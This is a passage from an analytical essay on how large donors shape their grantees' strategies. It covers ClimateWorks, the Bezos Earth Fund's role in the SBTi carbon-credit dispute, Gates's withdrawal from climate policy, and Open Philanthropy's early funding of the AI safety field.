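The "not" is almost certainly a mistake. NCRP introduced the analysis as showing an "increase in overlapped funding", and it looked for recipients that got money from both ClimateWorks and at least one of ClimateWorks' 69 funders in the same year. The records came from Candid, which collects data on grants, but NCRP gives only the percentages and doesn't list the matched recipients. To confirm the right reading, someone would have to repeat the match in Candid's records. Until then, the 83% is poor evidence for either side.

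Even a real overlap of 83% would not prove much. If each of the 69 funders independently had a 2.5% chance of supporting a given group in any year, the chance that at least one of them supported it would be 83%. If each had a chance of just over 0.8%, it would be 44%. The overlap could therefore have nearly doubled because the funders were making about three times as many climate grants. Foundations' climate giving more than doubled between 2015 and 2020. A better test would compare ClimateWorks' grantees with similar groups that it turned down.

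ClimateWorks can fairly say that some of these choices are not its own. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2022 that it has no endowment and that its funders often earmark their money and frequently ignore its advice. But it has some freedom. Packard Foundation's *ClimateWorks Foundation* page lists a $10 million grant for general support in 2025. Helen Mountford, who became chief executive in 2022, described ClimateWorks' role as supporting all of climate philanthropy, "so definitely not a gorilla", in Inside Philanthropy's *Seven Questions with Helen Mountford, President and CEO of ClimateWorks Foundation*.

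### What grantees told ClimateWorks

ClimateWorks' grantees are much happier with it than NCRP is. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveys grantees for many foundations, questioned them anonymously in mid-2024. According to ClimateWorks, they praised its research, global programs and role in bringing people together, and credited it with results that would not have happened otherwise. The median grant grew from $200,000 in 2021 to $250,000, and the share of grantees with multiyear support rose from 33% to 46%. Grantees with longer or less restricted grants rated ClimateWorks higher on trust.

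Nearly a quarter asked for more clarity about ClimateWorks' priorities and how their own work fitted in, the most common theme in the written comments. Clearer priorities can save groups from wasting time on hopeless proposals, but they can also make grantees more alike by making it easier to write the proposal the funder hopes to see. ClimateWorks has promised more meetings and materials about its strategy, but has not said whether grantees will have more say in setting it.

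Anonymity makes grantees less afraid of offending a funder, but this survey, like Delfin and Tang's, went only to groups that had received grants. It therefore missed everyone ClimateWorks had turned down or discouraged from applying. A grantee that changed its plans years ago to suit ClimateWorks might now be satisfied, and might not remember the change as a concession. The public summary also comes from ClimateWorks itself and gives few figures to support the praise.

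### Groups outside the shared strategy

Morena complains that groups outside the big funders' strategy struggle for money, and the survey leaves those groups out. Inside Philanthropy's *Amid Calls for More Climate Philanthropy, Report Instead Asks for Greater Focus* describes Morena's 2022 report on the subject. Morena writes that many foundations still prefer an elitist, market-centered approach that treats business and political leaders as the main source of change. Morena recommends unrestricted multiyear grants, more staff with experience in social movements, and giving communities a say in who gets money. EDGE Funders Alliance, a network of funders that support social movements, published the report with a United Nations research institute.

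The Chronicle of Philanthropy found a group that fits Morena's description. Link Houston wants better bus service, sidewalks and bike lanes so that people drive less, while ClimateWorks' transport program concentrates on electric vehicles. Link Houston applied for some large grants but got little interest from big climate funders. Its support came from the Hive Fund, a smaller regranting organization, which gave it $300,000 over three years. This does not prove the large funders refused it because of its strategy, since they also turn down many groups that agree with them.

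In 2021, ClimateWorks tried to reach new groups by inviting climate justice organizations to propose projects for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Many of these organizations oppose the technology because they think it will prolong fossil fuel production and put more industrial plants in poor neighborhoods. Basav Sen of the Institute for Policy Studies, who met with ClimateWorks about it, said they "kept going round in circles". ClimateWorks replied that carbon removal is necessary and pointed to a United Nations report that calls for it. It may well be right, but the groups could apply only for work that ClimateWorks had already decided to support, so the open call did little for those with a different theory of change.

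Charlotte Pera's best-known answer to Morena concerns a different charge, made in *The climate brokers* (Morena, 2020), that foundations have consistently worked to fit American positions into international climate agreements. When Inside Philanthropy put a version of this to Pera, she said she had led ClimateWorks since 2012 and "I never think about that". She added that ClimateWorks wanted the strongest possible climate policies and a fully committed United States. She also said she had never heard of Morena. Pera and Morena could both be right, because a funder that wants an agreement to work has good reason to keep the United States in it, whether or not it cares about American interests.

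In *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*, Larry Kramer of Hewlett answered the charge that ClimateWorks funded a closed circle. He said it kept paying the regional foundations from its early years because it thought it had to in order to get them to "play ball" and share information. That turned out to be untrue, and he expected the payments to end within a year or two. He agreed that looking like an insiders' club hurt the work. Kramer thus conceded a good part of Morena's point about access, and his account shows a funder using grants to buy cooperation.

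A funder with firm goals can still support groups with different strategies. *Foundations as policy entrepreneurs in the climate movement* (2025) examines the KR Foundation's support for campaigns to ban fossil fuel advertising, using documents and interviews with the foundation and its grantees. The grantees pursued different, complementary strategies, and the foundation helped them learn from each other. But they all worked against fossil fuel advertising, so a group that thought such bans were a waste of time would have needed another funder.

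### Packard's diagnosis and Climate Breakthrough

In 2015, Packard, one of ClimateWorks' founders, commissioned a report on the gaps in climate philanthropy. Its findings, as summarized on Climate Breakthrough's *About Us* page, were close to Morena's. The report found that funders and grantees both had reasons to prefer small improvements to ambitious ideas, which were harder to measure and to get past a board of trustees. Grantees would therefore "propose and pursue only ideas they thought would align with what donors wanted." A few large funders, mostly in North America and Europe, also supplied a disproportionate share of the money, which limited the range of people and ideas that got support.

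This is unusually good evidence that grantees guess at what funders want, because Packard had no reason to exaggerate a problem it had helped create. The published summary includes no grantee names or numbers, so it cannot show how many good ideas never became proposals, which would be hard for a funder to count.

Packard responded by starting a program in 2016 with the Oak and Good Energies foundations. The program, now called Climate Breakthrough, funds individuals instead of organizations, giving each about $3 million over at least three years. It lets them choose their own strategy and asks for very little reporting. It was modeled partly on DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, and partly on venture capital.

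The first recipient, John Hepburn, wanted to persuade insurers to stop covering fossil fuel projects. Many people, including some in philanthropy, thought this was too radical. Devex's *How Climate Philanthropy Can Solve its Innovation Challenge* (2024) reports that dozens of major companies have since adopted policies to stop insuring coal. Tessa Khan used a 2018 grant to expand lawsuits against national governments, some of which lost and had to strengthen their climate plans. Tzeporah Berman started a campaign for a treaty against the spread of fossil fuels, which 13 countries had endorsed by May 2024.

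The program chose these examples and did not list the grants that failed. Endorsing a treaty also does not by itself cut emissions. But the three pursued different strategies, and at least Hepburn's would probably have had trouble getting money from a funder that wanted a safe project.

Climate Breakthrough is small compared with the system it was meant to correct. The money Packard gave ClimateWorks between 2011 and 2015 would have paid for about a hundred of Climate Breakthrough's grants. Applicants can still guess that the program wants a bold plan from an impressive person. But grantees can change their plans without asking, and they have at least three years before they need to impress a funder again.

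## Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates as climate donors: arrival and retreat

The foundations behind ClimateWorks had trustees and program staff, who would have needed months to start or stop a large climate program. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, could each do so largely on his own.

Donors like Bezos and Gates can harm a grantee in two ways. They can sway its judgment, so that it endorses something it would otherwise have rejected, or they can leave, so that it has to drop work it still believes in. Critics of the two men often conflate these harms, but they require different evidence. Showing that a donor swayed a grantee's judgment means working out what the grantee would have decided without the money. A departure is much easier to document, although the harm it does depends on how much the grantee relied on that donor.

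### The Bezos Earth Fund's first grants

In February 2020, Bezos pledged to give away $10 billion by the end of the decade through a new organization, the Bezos Earth Fund. It had made $1.4 billion in grants by March 2022, more than ClimateWorks had made in fourteen years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

Environmental justice groups, which work on pollution and climate damage in poor and minority communities, expected most of this money to go to large organizations. Deceleration's *The Climate Movement Needs to Move Beyond Billionaire-Backed Philanthropies* describes how the justice groups quickly began working together to press Bezos's team for a share. In August, Bezos and his partner Lauren Sánchez met Jacqueline Patterson, who directed climate justice work at the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Patterson told the Chronicle that the couple listened and that Sánchez was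 excited about supporting grassroots groups.

In November, Patterson heard that five big environmental groups would get $100 million each, while a handful of justice groups would get $2 million each. "I was livid," she said. After she and others objected, the fund came back with a much larger offer. The final list, which GreenVC reproduces, had 16 recipients and a total of $791 million:

| Recipients | Amount | Share |
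|---|---|---|
| Five large environmental groups, including EDF and NRDC | $500 million | 63% |
| Five environmental justice groups | $151 million | 19% |
| ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation | $80 million | 10% |
| Four others | $60 million | 8% |

If the "handful" was five groups, the objections raised their combined grants from about $10 million to $151 million. Some of the increase may have been planned already. Inside Philanthropy's *First Details on Bezos's Massive Climate Giving Favor Big Greens, Predictable Approaches* (2020) reports that when the press obtained an early list, a spokesperson said it was incomplete and more grants would follow. But Patterson's account is specific, and the fund would have had little reason to mention $2 million if it already planned to give $43 million, the amount that three of the groups received. A donor who can decide alone can change course within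 days, which in this case helped the people who complained.

Nick Tilsen, whose Indigenous organization NDN Collective got $12 million from the Bezos Earth Fund, called Indigenous people "an afterthought" in the process. Senowa Mize-Fox of NCRP, the watchdog group that later examined ClimateWorks' grants, told Deceleration that the money for frontline groups "was never renewed". That may be true of the original grants, but in December 2021 the fund announced $130 million for 19 climate justice organizations. Andrew Steer, its chief executive at the time, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bezos Earth Fund Announces Recipients of Nearly $450 Million* (2021) that the fund wanted both the expertise of traditional groups and the "different and complementary skills" of justice groups.

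How much a grant matters to a recipient depends partly on the recipient's size. Trellis, a sustainability news site, put EDF's usual budget at about $230 million a year. If EDF spread its $100 million grant over three years, the money would cover about a seventh of its work. Bayou City Waterkeeper, a Houston group, grew from a budget of about $330,000 in 2021 to more than $1 million in 2023. Part of the money came from a new regranting fund that emerged from the organizing around Bezos's pledge. A small group whose budget triples this way has much more to lose than EDF if its donors move on.

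### The Science Based Targets dispute

The most serious allegation against the Earth Fund concerns the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which judges whether companies' plans to cut emissions fit the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. In 2021, the fund gave SBTi $18 million over three years.

SBTi had not let companies meet their targets with carbon credits, which certify that somebody else has avoided or absorbed a certain amount of emissions. On April 9, 2024, its board announced that it had decided to allow them for "Scope 3" emissions, which come mostly from a company's suppliers and customers. One projection found that the change would be worth $19 billion or more to the carbon credit market, according to The Guardian's *Why climate experts are wary of the Bezos Earth Fund* (2024).

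SBTi's staff learned of the decision when everyone else did. Trellis' *Read the leaked protest letter from SBTi staff* (2024) prints their response, signed on behalf of "an overwhelming majority". They pointed out that SBTi's own procedures did not let the board make the decision alone, and that nobody had consulted the independent Technical Council, which has to approve new standards. In another internal letter, dozens of staff called for the chief executive and several board members to resign. One of the board members was Iván Duque, a former president of Colombia and a fellow of the Bezos Earth Fund.

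The case against the fund rests largely on timing. In February 2024, SBTi's technical advisers saw a Scope 3 proposal that did not include carbon credits, according to a protest letter from 31 advisers quoted by IATP, an agriculture and trade policy group. In March, the Earth Fund held a two-day meeting in London on how companies should use credits. Terra.do's *Tumult at a Key Corporate Sustainability Watchdog* recounts that attendees told the Financial Times the fund argued for credits. Bloomberg reported that only two SBTi representatives were there and that they faced "a barrage of implicit and direct requests" from leaders of carbon market standards to relax their position. Its account does not attribute these requests to the fund. The board made its announcement a few weeks later.

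The fund also had a stake in the result. By May 2024, it had given at least $45 million to carbon market projects. One was a plan to help developing countries close coal plants with money from selling carbon credits. The Bezos Earth Fund's *Countries, Companies Signal Support for Energy Transition Accelerator* (2023) lists Amazon among the companies interested in the plan.

These events are fairly well documented, but the claim that the meeting or the money caused the board's decision is an inference. Juliette de Grandpré, one of SBTi's technical advisers, told the Guardian it was "hard not to see a link". The fund replied that it had no part in the announcement, that the London meeting had nothing to do with it, and that some board members had supported carbon markets before then. SBTi had also started collecting evidence on credits months before the meeting. Showing that the fund changed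 the board's mind would require the board's minutes or correspondence, or a trustee willing to talk.

The staff letter that Trellis printed does not mention the fund, either. Staff complain in it that the board broke the rules, which the board could have done for its own reasons. If the trustees already favored credits, it is more useful to ask how people with that view came to be on the board. Duque joined in September 2023, according to OpenCharities, two years after the fund made its grant. That sequence fits a donor placing an ally, but it also fits a young organization recruiting a well-known politician who happened to have ties to its donor.

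The board did not get its way that summer. SBTi soon clarified that it had not changed any rules and then published its review of the evidence. According to the NewClimate Institute, where de Grandpré works, the review clearly shows that credits are ineffective for meeting corporate targets. An accompanying discussion paper ruled out counting credits from outside a company's supply chain toward those targets. If the fund did sway the board, SBTi's staff and advisers were able to resist.

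The evidence is better for a milder complaint, that the fund's money amplifies one side of the debate. Sam Van den plas of Carbon Market Watch, a group critical of offsetting, warned in the Guardian that funding for supporters of carbon markets could drown out critics. In June 2024, six conservation and environmental groups wrote to SBTi in support of limited use of credits (WCS 2024). At least three had received large Bezos grants: EDF and the Nature Conservancy with $100 million each, and Conservation International with $20 million. EDF had long promoted emissions trading, so the grants did not create its position, but a group can argue for its position more effectively with another $100 million. The fund denies that its grants are unbalanced and says they are meant to raise the quality of credits.

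Some of the fund's critics spoke to the Guardian anonymously because they feared for their funding. This fear gives the fund influence even if it never threatened anyone. Their anonymity also makes the allegations harder to check, because readers cannot tell which of these critics had direct knowledge of SBTi.

### How the Bezos grant ended

In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Earth Fund had stopped supporting SBTi. According to Energy Connects' *Bezos Earth Fund Cuts Ties With Climate Standards Group, FT Says* (2025), the newspaper linked the withdrawal to staff complaints about the fund's influence, while others saw it as a response to President Trump's policies. Doreen Stabinsky, a member of SBTi's Technical Council, said "Bezos is bowing down to Trump", according to The Guardian's *Jeff Bezos’ Earth Fund Cuts Off a Key Nonprofit*.

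Both organizations said that the three-year grant had simply run out and SBTi had not asked for more, so the fund had made no decision to end its support. The dates support this account. The fund made its last payment in November 2023, according to ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative*. This was five months before the staff revolt and a year before Trump's election, so neither can explain why the payments stopped. The revolt and the election could still explain why nobody arranged a second grant. SBTi might not have wanted another fight over Bezos money, or might have expected the fund to say no.

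SBTi was well placed to cope. The Charity Commission for England and Wales lists its income as £22.2 million and its spending as £9.9 million for the period ending in December 2024. The difference would pay for more than a year of work at that rate. But with Bezos gone, SBTi depended more on its other main donor, the IKEA Foundation, and staff who had worried about Bezos's influence had more reason to worry about the foundation's. SBTi's *How we are funded* lists the IKEA Foundation as its only core funder as of March 2025, and core funding had supplied 73% of its income the year before.

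*Governing Climate Credibility* (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed SBTi and four similar organizations and found that all five separate fundraising from technical standard-setting. However, they mostly lacked formal ways to evaluate their boards, and SBTi's trouble started with its board. The IKEA Foundation paid for the review and gave guidance on it. One reviewer, Kaya Axelsson, had publicly opposed the SBTi board's 2024 announcement, so not all the reviewers were inclined to be lenient toward SBTi.

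### Breakthrough Energy leaves policy work

Gates's climate organization, Breakthrough Energy, invested in clean energy companies, lobbied governments and gave grants to nonprofits. According to Impala's database summary *Breakthrough Energy Foundation*, it gave $71.9 million to 135 grantees in 2024, all by invitation.

In February 2025, Breakthrough Energy told many grantees that it would not renew their support. One was the Breakthrough Institute, an ecomodernist think tank unaffiliated with Gates's organization despite the name. Its two-year grant, worth about $1.2 million a year, ended that month. Ted Nordhaus, its executive director, said Breakthrough Energy had told the institute that all climate grants were "zeroed out" because Gates wanted to focus on global health after the Trump administration shut down the US foreign aid agency. Nordhaus had also heard that a reassessment had been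 under way for months. Hot Air's *Bill Gates Cuts Staff at His Climate Change Lobbying Group* (2025) quotes his account from the news site Heatmap.

The next month, Breakthrough Energy closed its policy office and laid off more than three dozen people in the United States and Europe. People familiar with Gates's thinking told the New York Times that he doubted the American team could achieve much with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House (Gelles, 2025).

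The team's main project was the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which Gates had personally lobbied for, and the team closed as Republicans were preparing to repeal many of the law's tax credits. Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended* notes that the closure removed one of the law's strongest defenders before the fight over repeal. Breakthrough Energy was also harder to replace because it was one of the few environmental nonprofits to support nuclear power, carbon capture and every other source of carbon-free energy.

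Nothing in these accounts suggests that Gates had distorted his grantees' judgment. The Breakthrough Institute had supported nuclear power long before this grant, and it could not have saved the grant by agreeing with him more, since he was ending climate grants altogether. The risk of a sudden exit may even weaken a donor's influence, because pleasing a funder is worth less if the funder may leave anyway. Suppose the hypothetical group from earlier, which chose strategy A to please its main funder although it thought B was better, also sees a 40% chance that the funder will quit the field whatever the group does. Its chance of renewal falls from 90% to 54% with A and from 50% to 30% with B, and B becomes very slightly the better choice. A nervous director might not reason this way, though, and might try even harder to please.

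### Who lost what, and who stepped in

Cipher, a climate news service that Breakthrough Energy supported, was the clearest case of dependence. It told readers in June 2025 that it would not have been possible without this support (Cipher, 2025). It also said that it would stop publishing in July, after nearly four years, and no other funder kept it going.

The losses of most other grantees are harder to judge, because the news reports give grant amounts but not the grantees' budgets. Breakthrough partly funded the energy team at Third Way, a centrist think tank. Josh Freed, who led the team, told Heatmap that the work would continue through the partners Breakthrough had brought together. Kindora, another grants database, puts Breakthrough's median grant at $450,000. Losing that much would be serious for a group with a budget of $1 million but minor for one with a budget of $20 million.

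How large the withdrawal looks also depends on the field it is measured against. Hot Air, a conservative blog, put Gates's share of climate groups' money at no more than 1%, without giving a source. The $71.9 million would be nearly 4% of the $1.9 billion that foundations gave to climate work in 2020, and a smaller share of the 2024 total, which was larger. But in the small field of energy innovation policy, Breakthrough was the largest funder, according to Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025).

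Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, provided the best-documented replacement funding. Within a month of the closure, it gave $3.5 million to start the Innovation Initiative, so that former Breakthrough staff could keep developing policy and coordinating advocates. It later set aside $600,000 for a "Breakthrough Energy Replacement Grant". Together these come to about 6% of what Breakthrough gave away in 2024. The comparison is rough, because many of Breakthrough's grants were not for policy and most of the new money paid for work that Breakthrough's own staff used to do.

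In October 2025, some of the former staff launched the Clean Economy Project to push for faster construction of energy projects and cheaper clean technology. It had ten people, according to *Bill Gates’s old climate lobbyists launch a new firm*. Its president, Aliya Haq, had led a team of 20 at Breakthrough, according to Climate One's *Aliya Haq*. The new group has more than ten funders, so it should be better able to survive losing one. But it has not said who they are or how much each gives, so one funder could still be supplying most of the money.

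Some of the policies that Breakthrough cared about survived without it. In July 2025, Congress cut support for wind and solar power but kept tax credits for newer technologies and an Energy Department office that lends to energy projects. Founders Pledge gives some of the credit for saving the loan office to eight conservative groups, whose work it had helped coordinate with a $1 million grant. Founders Pledge has an interest in claiming such successes because it uses them to raise money, but Republicans were plausibly more willing to listen to conservatives than to an organization founded by Gates, who had given about $50 million to support Kamala Harris's campaign. If so, Gates may have been right that his Washington team had little chance with the new Congress. That would justify moving the money to a group with better prospects, but it would hardly justify dropping all the grantees at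 once.

Heatmap reported in March 2025 that the cuts did not seem to affect Gates's investments in clean energy companies. But by February 2026, Breakthrough Energy had stopped making new investments from its Catalyst fund, according to Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026). Catalyst, a fund of more than $1 billion for the first large plants using new technologies, had supported ten companies. Gates had written in October 2025 that his priority was global health, though he still supported the Paris Agreement.

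Bezos's Earth Fund, by contrast, was still making grants in 2026, led since 2025 by Tom Taylor, a former head of Amazon's Alexa division. Fortune (2026) lists a $1 billion commitment to changing food and farming and, in February 2026, $3.5 million to speed up nuclear construction, a cause Gates's policy office had supported. The fund had made only about $2 billion in grants by May 2024. To keep Bezos's promise, it would have to give at least $1.2 billion a year from then until the end of 2030, more than twice its earlier pace.

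## Open Philanthropy and the making of the AI safety field, 2015–2023

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, left most funding decisions to a staff, though they could have entered and left a field as suddenly as Bezos or Gates. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no employees. In late 2011, it partnered with GiveWell, which researches charities for donors. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017, according to a short history on the EA Forum, a discussion site. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has always been close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good with limited money.

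Tuna recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that people advised the couple to give to whatever they felt passionate about, which did not help because they had no cause in mind. Their staff compared causes by how important they were, how much other donors neglected them, and whether money could make a difference. Other donors largely neglected AI safety when Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, which counted in its favor. Tuna felt more at home in global health, and says she came to share her colleagues' urgency about AI only after watching the technology improve year after year.

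The staff also studied the history of philanthropy, which Open Philanthropy later listed as an area of work. In April 2013, Tuna and Alexander Berger, then a GiveWell researcher, talked to Larry Kramer and three of his colleagues at the Hewlett Foundation about climate change. Hewlett told them that its grantees and others had won policies that would cut 2030 emissions by 11 billion tons, but that it could not easily work out its own share of the credit. It had few program officers, so it let the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks select grantees, and it gave both organizations general support because their goals matched its own. GiveWell's *A conversation about climate change at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2013) contains nothing about the trouble at ClimateWorks, which its funders were then restructuring.

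Good Ventures had already chosen a very similar arrangement by then, so the conversation cannot have inspired it. Open Philanthropy worked like a regranting organization with one main client, and it avoided the quarrels among founders that had led McKnight to stop supporting ClimateWorks.

### From a few donors to $330 million

People had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for years before Open Philanthropy funded any of that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford a few years later. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the two institutes wrote most of the early influential work. A small group of private donors supported the field until 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to a new organization, the Future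 of Life Institute.

Open Philanthropy then built a grant program under its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, and quickly became the field's main grantmaker. By 2023, it had given $330 million, 200 times what MIRI spent in 2015 ($1.65 million). For most of this period, the field had no other grantmaker of comparable size. Campos and Schiff do not estimate Open Philanthropy's share of all outside funding, and AI companies also paid for safety research by their own staff.

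### How a grant is made

A program officer at Open Philanthropy investigates a possible grant, writes the case for it and asks senior staff to approve it. Open Philanthropy also holds open calls for applications, but officers find or shape much of what they fund. They look for work that nobody is doing, then ask a researcher to propose it or search for somebody to start an organization. Even applicants who make the first approach may receive a different grant from the one they requested. OpenAI first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership and a seat on OpenAI's board.

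Officers also comment on grantees' plans, suggest people to hire, make introductions and bring grantees together to discuss priorities. This can help a new organization a great deal, but the organization may find it hard to ignore advice from the person who will recommend or oppose its next grant. The hypothetical group that guessed at its funder's wishes would have to guess less if it talked to its program officer every month. It could safely choose strategy B if the officer had no preference between A and B, but it would also know for certain if the officer preferred A.

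Open Philanthropy published its reasons for some of its large or unusual grants. Someone other than the grant's investigator wrote these accounts, and grantees usually read them before publication, so the internal discussions were probably blunter. The accounts still contain criticism of grantees that most foundations would keep private.

### A research group and its reviewers

In 2016, MIRI worked mainly on mathematical questions about how a highly reliable AI system would reason. Few people outside MIRI could judge this research, so Open Philanthropy organized a review before deciding on a grant. MIRI picked five recent results for the review, four of which dealt with how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check.

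Two technical advisers reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The staff and advisers then met for a day. Open Philanthropy reported that most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive, and that all of it together was about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers also thought this research especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, led to world-changing systems within 20 years.

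MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the ideas. If so, the poor reviews are weaker evidence against MIRI's work than they seem. The advisers also had their own views about how safety research should be done. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, preferred experiments on existing AI methods, and Campos and Schiff describe them and Karnofsky as the leaders of a group that was more hopeful than MIRI about making AI safe. But Christiano thought more highly of MIRI's work than the other advisers did, and the outside academics had no obvious stake in the argument.

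Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Instead, it gave $500,000 for one year. It explained that its assessment might be wrong, that the field needed people with unusual approaches, and that MIRI deserved some reward for describing the problem early and for the time it had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy mostly had firm preferences, but this grant was a small attempt to diversify. MIRI expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other donors that year, so the grant made up 20% to 24% of its expected income, while the larger grant would have made up 43% to 48%. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date and said its growth plans still relied on other donors.

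Open Philanthropy soon increased its funding for MIRI despite its doubts. In 2017, it renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had rejected. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists another $2.65 million over two years. A committee on support for effective altruism groups investigated that grant. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $7.7 million over two years, which MIRI announced as its largest grant to date. The new grant provided about $3.85 million a year, more than twice the yearly sum that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016.

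It is hard to tell whether Open Philanthropy changed MIRI's research. In May 2016, before the first grant, MIRI announced a second research program closer to ordinary machine learning, which Open Philanthropy cited as a reason for hope. The funder's staff had been talking to MIRI for years, so MIRI may have known what they would like. But machine learning was advancing quickly, and a group that wanted to make AI safe had good reason to study it without prompting.

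### The seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. The grant was 60 times the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI and, according to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined.

At the time, most of OpenAI's work went into making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it wanted to get close to one of the few organizations that might build transformative AI, and named only OpenAI and DeepMind as clear candidates. It expected the money itself to do some good, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky would join the board, visit about once a week, and encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI's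 early enthusiasm for distributing AI as widely as possible, and hoped that their different starting assumptions would lead to useful discussions.

People at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had close personal ties. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant. It did not mention that Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, the year before.

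Critics inside the AI safety community have argued ever since that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology they feared. Campos and Schiff summarize the usual defense: OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, and the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in how OpenAI treated safety. Microsoft's eventual $13 billion investment supports the first part of this defense. But if OpenAI could easily do without the $30 million, it also had less reason to listen to the donor. An endorsement would have been harder to replace than money, and Hoffman thought OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement of a respected safety funder.

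It is uncertain what the board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy promised to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI. OpenAI produced influential safety research in these years, but Amodei and Christiano had been at the dinner where its founders planned the company, and their best-known joint safety paper came out the year before the grant. They would probably have done much of this research without Karnofsky on the board.

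Open Philanthropy also wrote that it was usually reluctant to provide too large a share of any organization's funding. It was comfortable with its share at OpenAI but less comfortable with its share at other AI safety grantees. It had therefore noticed the problem of dependence by 2017.

### Expertise for Washington

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. The funder expected governments to make major decisions about AI and wanted them to have good advice. It also worried that security officials cared too much about staying ahead in technology, which could make accidents or an arms race more likely. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organization. Its director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

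Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* warns that heavy regulation of AI might come too early and do harm, and that CSET might accidentally encourage it. This published reasoning does not fit the picture of a funder buying support for regulation. Open Philanthropy also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He later left for the Biden White House, but Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million in August 2021, on top of $8 million that January. By then, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. It named Open Philanthropy as its main funder and thanked several others, including Hewlett.

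Open Philanthropy then set out to place people inside the government. It advertised six- or twelve-month fellowships, starting in 2022, in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The consultants who ran the program turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes Horizon's purpose as supplying public servants who understand technology to lawmakers who often don't. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows.

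A fellowship gives a funder less control than a report or a lobbying campaign because the fellow works for a senator or an agency. But Congress had so few technical staff that one fellow who understood AI could matter a great deal in an office.

### What the money favored

If the $330 million total includes all these grants, they made up more than two-fifths of it:

| Grantee | Years of grants | Total | Share of $330 million |
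|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016, 2017, 2019, 2020 | $14.6 million | 4% |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | 9% |
| CSET | 2019, 2021 | $101.9 million | 31% |
| First Horizon fellows | 2022 | $2.9 million | 1% |

Campos and Schiff write that the field concentrated on technical research until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that Open Philanthropy then rapidly increased its grants for policy. The grants to CSET complicate this account, because by 2021 this one policy center had received more than twice as much as MIRI and OpenAI together. But CSET also studied many security questions that have little to do with AI catastrophes, and a think tank with 50 staff costs more than a few mathematicians. The rest of the $330 million paid for university researchers, conferences, fellowships, training and other things.

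Training may have mattered more than its low cost suggests. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to Stanford students to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Their project became MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Its first group had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 people at a time. Berger, who became Open Philanthropy's chief executive, cites it as an important grantee that did not look important at first. He chose the example knowing it had succeeded, but the grant was small enough to be a reasonable gamble even if it had failed.

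Public campaigns to halt AI development received little funding. Campos and Schiff found that the largest AI safety protest movement was very small and consisted overwhelmingly of experts. They suggest that the field's technical outlook left the public with nothing to do, since few people can help solve a problem in computer science. The field therefore had nobody to pressure AI companies from outside while its insiders negotiated with them. Animal welfare campaigners had used both tactics together against McDonald's.

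Open Philanthropy's strategy probably explains most of this. It was trying to work with leading AI companies and feared premature regulation as late as 2019, so funding a campaign to stop those companies would have contradicted its approach. Before ChatGPT, there was also little public concern about AI for a campaign to organize. Campos and Schiff offer a less flattering explanation, that friendships with AI executives may have made it harder for core organizations to fund anything too hostile to the industry. A list of the campaigners who applied and the reasons they were refused would help show how much each explanation accounts for.

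### Influence in Congress

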